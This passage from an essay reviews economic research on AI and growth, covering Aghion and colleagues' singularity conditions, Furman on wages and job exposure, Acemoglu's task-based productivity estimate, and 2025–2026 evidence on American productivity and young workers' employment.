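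But this comforting result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, and in reality machines also improve. Restrepo showed the authors that capital's share can approach 100% if automation is fast enough.

The data do not clearly support either version. Aghion and colleagues compared American industries between 2004 and 2014 and found little correlation between the number of robots an industry installed and the change in its capital share. Carmakers dominate such comparisons, since the motor industry bought more than half of all new industrial robots in 2014. Unions and the market power of large firms also affect the capital share, so a weak correlation does not refute the displacement effect, though it does not support it either.

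The evidence that something slows growth is stronger. The fastest computer of 2016 was more than a hundred billion times as fast as Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943, yet economic growth had not sped up. Power stations had become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get.

### When growth could still explode

Aghion and colleagues nevertheless take seriously the idea of a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive. They distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time, from a Type II explosion, in which income becomes infinite by a particular date.

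If machines can do every task in producing goods, more machines produce more output, which can be invested in still more machines, and the supply of workers no longer limits production. Growth then accelerates forever (Type I), as long as technology keeps improving. If machines can do every task in research, they also speed up the discovery of new ideas, which leads to Type II if existing ideas make new ones easier to find.

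With an elasticity below one, any essential task that machines cannot do prevents both. With an elasticity of exactly one, partial automation can be enough. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and income still becomes infinite if ideas raise output strongly enough. On his corrected copy of the chapter, Charles Jones thanks Phil Trammell for finding an error in the published proof and supplying a correct one, and links to another, "elegant" proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. In proving a result from the same book, an AI system has done some of the abstract problem-solving that Acemoglu and Restrepo thought AI lacked.

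"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" gives several reasons to doubt that the conditions for an explosion in growth would hold. Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and smarter researchers, human or AI, would not increase the number of ideas available to find. Even a superintelligence would face physical limits, such as those on power stations. Growth could even slow if AI made inventions obsolete too quickly for anyone to profit from the human research still needed to put them to use.

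Two later papers develop the same idea under the name "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, 87% of the TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would have been lost. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues in its historical pattern, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic", so the gap between the two scenarios is more informative than either date. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but hasten the harm, because an attacker has to break only one of them.

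### Furman's worry that this time could be the same

In *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation*, Furman (2019) agrees that machines have been taking jobs for centuries and most people still have one. People who are relaxed about automation usually point this out, but Furman is not reassured by it. Over long periods, about 95% of Americans who want a job at any given time can find one. But wages have to adjust for this to happen, and people may keep their jobs only because they accept less pay.

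Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, saw this in American pay. Full-time workers with only a high-school diploma earned over 70% as much as those with at least a college degree in 1975, but just over 50% as much by 2016. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work also fell, from 98% in the 1950s to 89% in 2016, and the decline was concentrated among those with no more than a high-school education. The share of women rose for much of this time because of social changes, but it too had been falling since about 2000.

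Economists who expect displaced workers to find new jobs are describing the long run. Furman replies that the "short run" can last for decades, and may never end if new technologies keep arriving. Allen (2021) provides historical support for this concern in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*. He reports that the average real wage was flat during Britain's Industrial Revolution and again after 1970, although output per worker grew in both periods.

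Automation only partly explains the American figures. Furman also blames globalisation and notes that pay depends on education and unions. Other rich countries had much the same technology, yet inequality rose less and men's participation in the labour force mostly fell less. This makes the American figures weaker evidence that automation harms workers, but it strengthens his argument that governments can influence the outcome. He wanted more training, help finding jobs, a higher minimum wage and stronger collective bargaining. He opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because most existing benefits go to people in the lower half of the income distribution, who would get less if the same money were divided among everyone.

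Furman still thought the problem so far was too little automation, because productivity was growing by only 1% a year in the advanced economies. But he expected the pressure from AI to fall mainly on low-paid workers. Using risk estimates that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2013, his council found that 83% of occupations paying less than $20 an hour were at risk, against 4% of those paying more than $40. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thought far fewer jobs were at risk overall but found a similar pattern. They rated 44% of jobs held by people without a high-school diploma as highly automatable, against 1% of those held by university graduates. Aghion and colleagues thought AI might instead increasingly take over the work of highly skilled people, such as lawyers and radiologists.

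## What economists came to expect, and what has happened since

In spring 2026 EconPapers, a database of economics research, listed 246 citations of the book that Agrawal and colleagues edited. The working-paper versions of two chapters had 229 (Acemoglu and Restrepo) and 137 (Aghion and colleagues). These counts are respectable but a crude measure of influence, because the same citing paper can appear in more than one of them, and a paper that mentions a work in passing counts as much as one built on its model.

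Later researchers took two of the volume's ideas from subsequent papers rather than from the original chapters. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson published a fuller paper on the J-curve, and the New York Fed (2026) based a diagram of AI's effects on it. In 2024 Acemoglu built a much-discussed forecast on a task-based model, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reused his framework.

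Central bankers often draw on work that predates the 2019 volume. In a speech titled *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) takes the definition of a general purpose technology from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 article and the story of the electric factory from a 1990 article by Paul David. Barr also uses the J-curve but cites no chapter of the volume. On the same day, the president of the San Francisco Fed (2026) remarked that "transformations take time" and counted nearly 100 years from Michael Faraday's first electric current to the boost in productivity. In June, Rinehart (2026) also used David's article when telling a US Senate committee about electric factories. Policymakers would probably have heard that AI resembles electricity even without the Toronto conference, but the J-curve owes more to the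 volume.

The historical view influences economists' forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected from several groups between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 leading economists by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. On average, the economists saw a 61% chance of at least "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts. Their reasons included slow adoption and the way earlier general purpose technologies had behaved. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, they expected growth of 3.5% a year. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy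 than about how soon it would arrive.

### Large gains that come late

The 2021 paper applied the J-curve to computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred firms' intangible capital from their stock market value, since investors pay more for a firm than its buildings and equipment are worth if they think it has other valuable assets. After counting the intangible capital tied to software and computer hardware, they estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was almost 16% above the official level. The gap had built up over decades, so the error in any one year was small. The method also depends on investors valuing firms correctly. Applied to 2026 share prices, it would produce an enormous estimate of intangible capital, which may be too high.

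Evidence from individual firms avoids this problem. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson studied manufacturers. According to Barr's summary, firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and those that persisted made larger gains later. This supports the J-curve, with two reservations. The early losses came from adjustment costs, whereas the dip in the 2019 chapter came mostly from not counting investment. And the firms that persisted and made the later gains may have been better run to begin with.

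Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto (2025) consider whether generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, can do for the economy what electricity did. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, they compare it with three inventions. Light bulbs raised productivity as people bought them, but brought no further gains after that. The dynamo, their example of a general purpose technology, kept prompting further inventions. The microscope improved research itself. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that it appears to pass all three tests of a general purpose technology. Applying that label requires less forecasting than it did in 2017, because adoption and spin-off products are now visible.

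Adoption has also been quick, as Crafts expected. Barr cites an estimate that generative AI spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer did after 1984. But only 17% of American firms said in a Census Bureau survey in December 2025 that they used AI in their business, and many of those are still experimenting.

American productivity growth has improved since the volume appeared. Output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is well above the 1.3% of 2005 to 2016 but below the 2.8% of the computer boom. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary a good deal. Brynjolfsson declared in February that the "harvest phase" of the J-curve was beginning,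 as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. This calls for some caution, because under the J-curve theory official figures overstate growth during the harvest phase.

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that productivity improved because firms kept too many workers during the pandemic and later let their numbers shrink. Output per hour rose because hours grew more slowly while output grew at its earlier pace, whereas in the computer boom of the late 1990s output itself sped up. Luck also found that the industries that had kept the most surplus labour later cut back the most, and that none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries would cut back most. The San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which removes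 the effect of working people and machines harder, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

Other evidence mostly supports this. Carollo and colleagues date most of the pickup to before generative AI spread. The Kansas City Fed found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the overall change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that St. Louis Fed researchers searched nearly 490,000 company earnings calls and did not find the missing gains there.

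Furman is more hopeful. He told Feng (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. He thought perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to use it well, while most had barely started and some were paying people to experiment but had seen few results so far. He expected productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, not the 10% some in Silicon Valley hope for.

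AI has already raised GDP in another way, through companies' heavy spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put this spending into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Investment in data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher. The stock market boom, which makes households feel richer, brought the total to about 0.6%. None of this is the productivity gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted, because a country can spend more on data centres without becoming more productive. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

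Software is the first place to look for the gains. Barr reports that AI tools helped the Federal Reserve halve the time it took to update hundreds of its own databases. But writing code is only part of the job, and people still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to customers. If firms learn to speed up those steps too, the remaining gains are only delayed. If they can't, Frey (2026) may be right to argue in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. National statistics do not yet show which is happening.

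### Modest gains from a few tasks

Acemoglu has a simpler reason for expecting little, which he set out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, released in 2024. It rests on Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of the economy add up:

TFP gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving

If a country spends 10% of its income on haulage and haulage becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 2%. For AI, Acemoglu started from estimates that it could do or help with about 20% of the economy's work, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of this within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. In experiments, AI tools had cut the labour cost of a task by an average of 27%. Labour is only a little over half of total cost, so the total cost of a task would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a TFP gain of 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowered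 the figure to just over 0.5%, because the experiments had mostly used tasks that are easy to learn.

The multiplication is hard to dispute, so the result depends on the inputs. Only the first row below is Acemoglu's; the others apply the same formula to larger inputs.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
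| Firms automate all the exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| AI can also do twice as many tasks | 40% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 0.6 points |
| Savings double as well | 40% | 28.8% | 11.5% | 1.2 points |

Published forecasts cover nearly the same range. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with more generous inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Karger and colleagues report Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. They also cite an OECD team that allowed for Baumol's cost disease and arrived at 0.25 to 0.6. Official forecasters have stayed near the bottom of the range. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects generative AI to speed up productivity growth, but Fortune (2026) reports that this would make the American economy only 1% larger in 2036 than it would otherwise be, or about 0.1 points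 a year. Luck cites the office's rule of thumb that even a 0.1-point change in productivity growth, sustained for ten years, changes total federal borrowing by about $300 billion.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. If AI became very cheap and very good at half of all tasks, the other half would limit growth, as in Aghion and colleagues' model. The simple multiplication would then overstate the gain.

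Critics mostly object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ones, above all faster research. Unlike a cheaper way to write invoices, which only saves money on invoices, a better way to find new drugs or materials creates things that were not in anyone's list of tasks and could keep raising the growth rate.

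This part of the forecast has held up worst. Acemoglu's list of exposed tasks reflects what language models could do in 2023, and the experiments tested assistants that helped a person write or answer customers. AI systems now complete long programming jobs on their own and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues cite the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize, as an example of AI speeding up research. It is no longer reasonable to assume that AI's contribution to science is too far off to matter within ten years, or that 20% is the limit of what AI can do.

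Other parts of the argument have held up better. Acemoglu considers a task hard to learn when success depends on context and nobody can easily say whether the result was good. A proof is extremely difficult to find but either works or doesn't, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can manage a ward or settle a dispute between colleagues. The share of tasks that firms find profitable to automate also depends on much besides what AI can do. In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) republished in translation, Acemoglu still expected AI to replace less than 5% of work over ten years. He cites a speech recognition program that reached 95% accuracy in 1997, after which consumers saw hardly any benefit for two decades.

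In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), a debate with one of the 2019 volume's editors, Acemoglu says that the technology is impressive, though he suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". The forecast of 0.66% now looks too low to be an upper limit, but the reported gains do not yet rule it out. Furman's half a point since 2019 would be less than 0.1 points a year if spread evenly, and perhaps 0.15 if it all came after ChatGPT.

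### Who is exposed

Economists' expectation that AI would mainly threaten low-paid workers has changed the most. In the estimates Furman used in 2019, most of the lowest-paid occupations were at risk but hardly any of the best-paid were. Those estimates suited machines that follow rules or handle objects. In their 2024 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock rated thousands of work tasks by whether a language model could speed them up, and found that better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. The title means that these language models are general purpose technologies. Aghion and colleagues guessed better than Furman's estimates when they wondered whether AI might affect lawyers and radiologists.

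However, exposure to AI does not necessarily harm workers. A language model that drafts half of a lawyer's letters may make the lawyer richer. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that hospitals need more radiologists than before, because each can read many more scans with AI. Well-paid people also usually find it easier to change jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2025) combined exposure with a measure of how well workers could adapt, and found that many of the most exposed would cope. The 7.2 million Americans who are highly exposed and badly placed to adapt are concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs. Furman's concern about people with few alternatives therefore still applies, although his estimates of which jobs are at risk no longer hold.

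Economists have more recently begun to worry about young workers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. Experienced workers in the same occupations had been largely unaffected, which would make sense if AI can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn on the job.

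It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar fall among young workers, but no link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were the main cause, the effect should be largest at the firms that use it. But a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI soon, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss this. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had barely changed.

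A study by Hampole and colleagues, which Barr cites, comes close to testing the task-based model. They found that AI replaced labour in particular tasks, but total employment hardly changed because workers moved to other tasks and firms expanded elsewhere. In the model's terms, the displacement and productivity effects roughly cancelled out. The reinstatement effect is harder to measure because nobody has a good count of the new tasks that AI has created for people.

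Call centres offer a more direct comparison with the 2019 volume, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues imagined AI cutting the workforce by 60%. Customer service is one of the exposed occupations in which, as Barr notes, young workers have fared worse than both experienced colleagues and young people in less exposed jobs. This fits the direction of the forecast, but beginners can fare worse without the whole workforce shrinking much. The forecast also spread the change over perhaps ten years but gave no start date, so it is hard to tell whether AI is behind schedule.

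### Assuming a much more capable AI

In September 2025 Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised another NBER conference, at Stanford, on "transformative AI". Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* presents it as building on the 2019 volume, which Agrawal had co-edited. In Toronto economists could treat machines that match people at everything as a distant possibility, but the Stanford organisers asked them to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center" and work out what would follow. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges", which include growth and incomes as well as safety and who holds the power to make decisions.

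The first assumption to be dropped is that people will always be better than machines at something. Restrepo, whose 2019 model with Acemoglu relied on it, now models an economy in which AI can eventually do all the essential work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income approaches zero even if people still have work. This result depends on computing power becoming extremely abundant, and the model does not predict when that will happen.

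Economists still expect delays and bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors in 2019, argues that even unlimited intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and people willing to use the results. Being able to do a wide range of research tasks would therefore matter more than being brilliant at a few, an application of Baumol's cost disease to research. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to waste much of this new intelligence at first, because managers have designed the work so that nobody needs to solve unusual problems. Factory owners similarly wasted much of the potential of electric motors when they attached them to the old shafts.

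Economists still look to the past for help, even when no past technology seems close enough. Betsey Stevenson, who also wrote for the 2019 volume, asks what people would do with their lives if machines did most of the valuable work. She takes her precedent from the women who found other purposes after household appliances took over much of the housework, rather than from steam or electricity.
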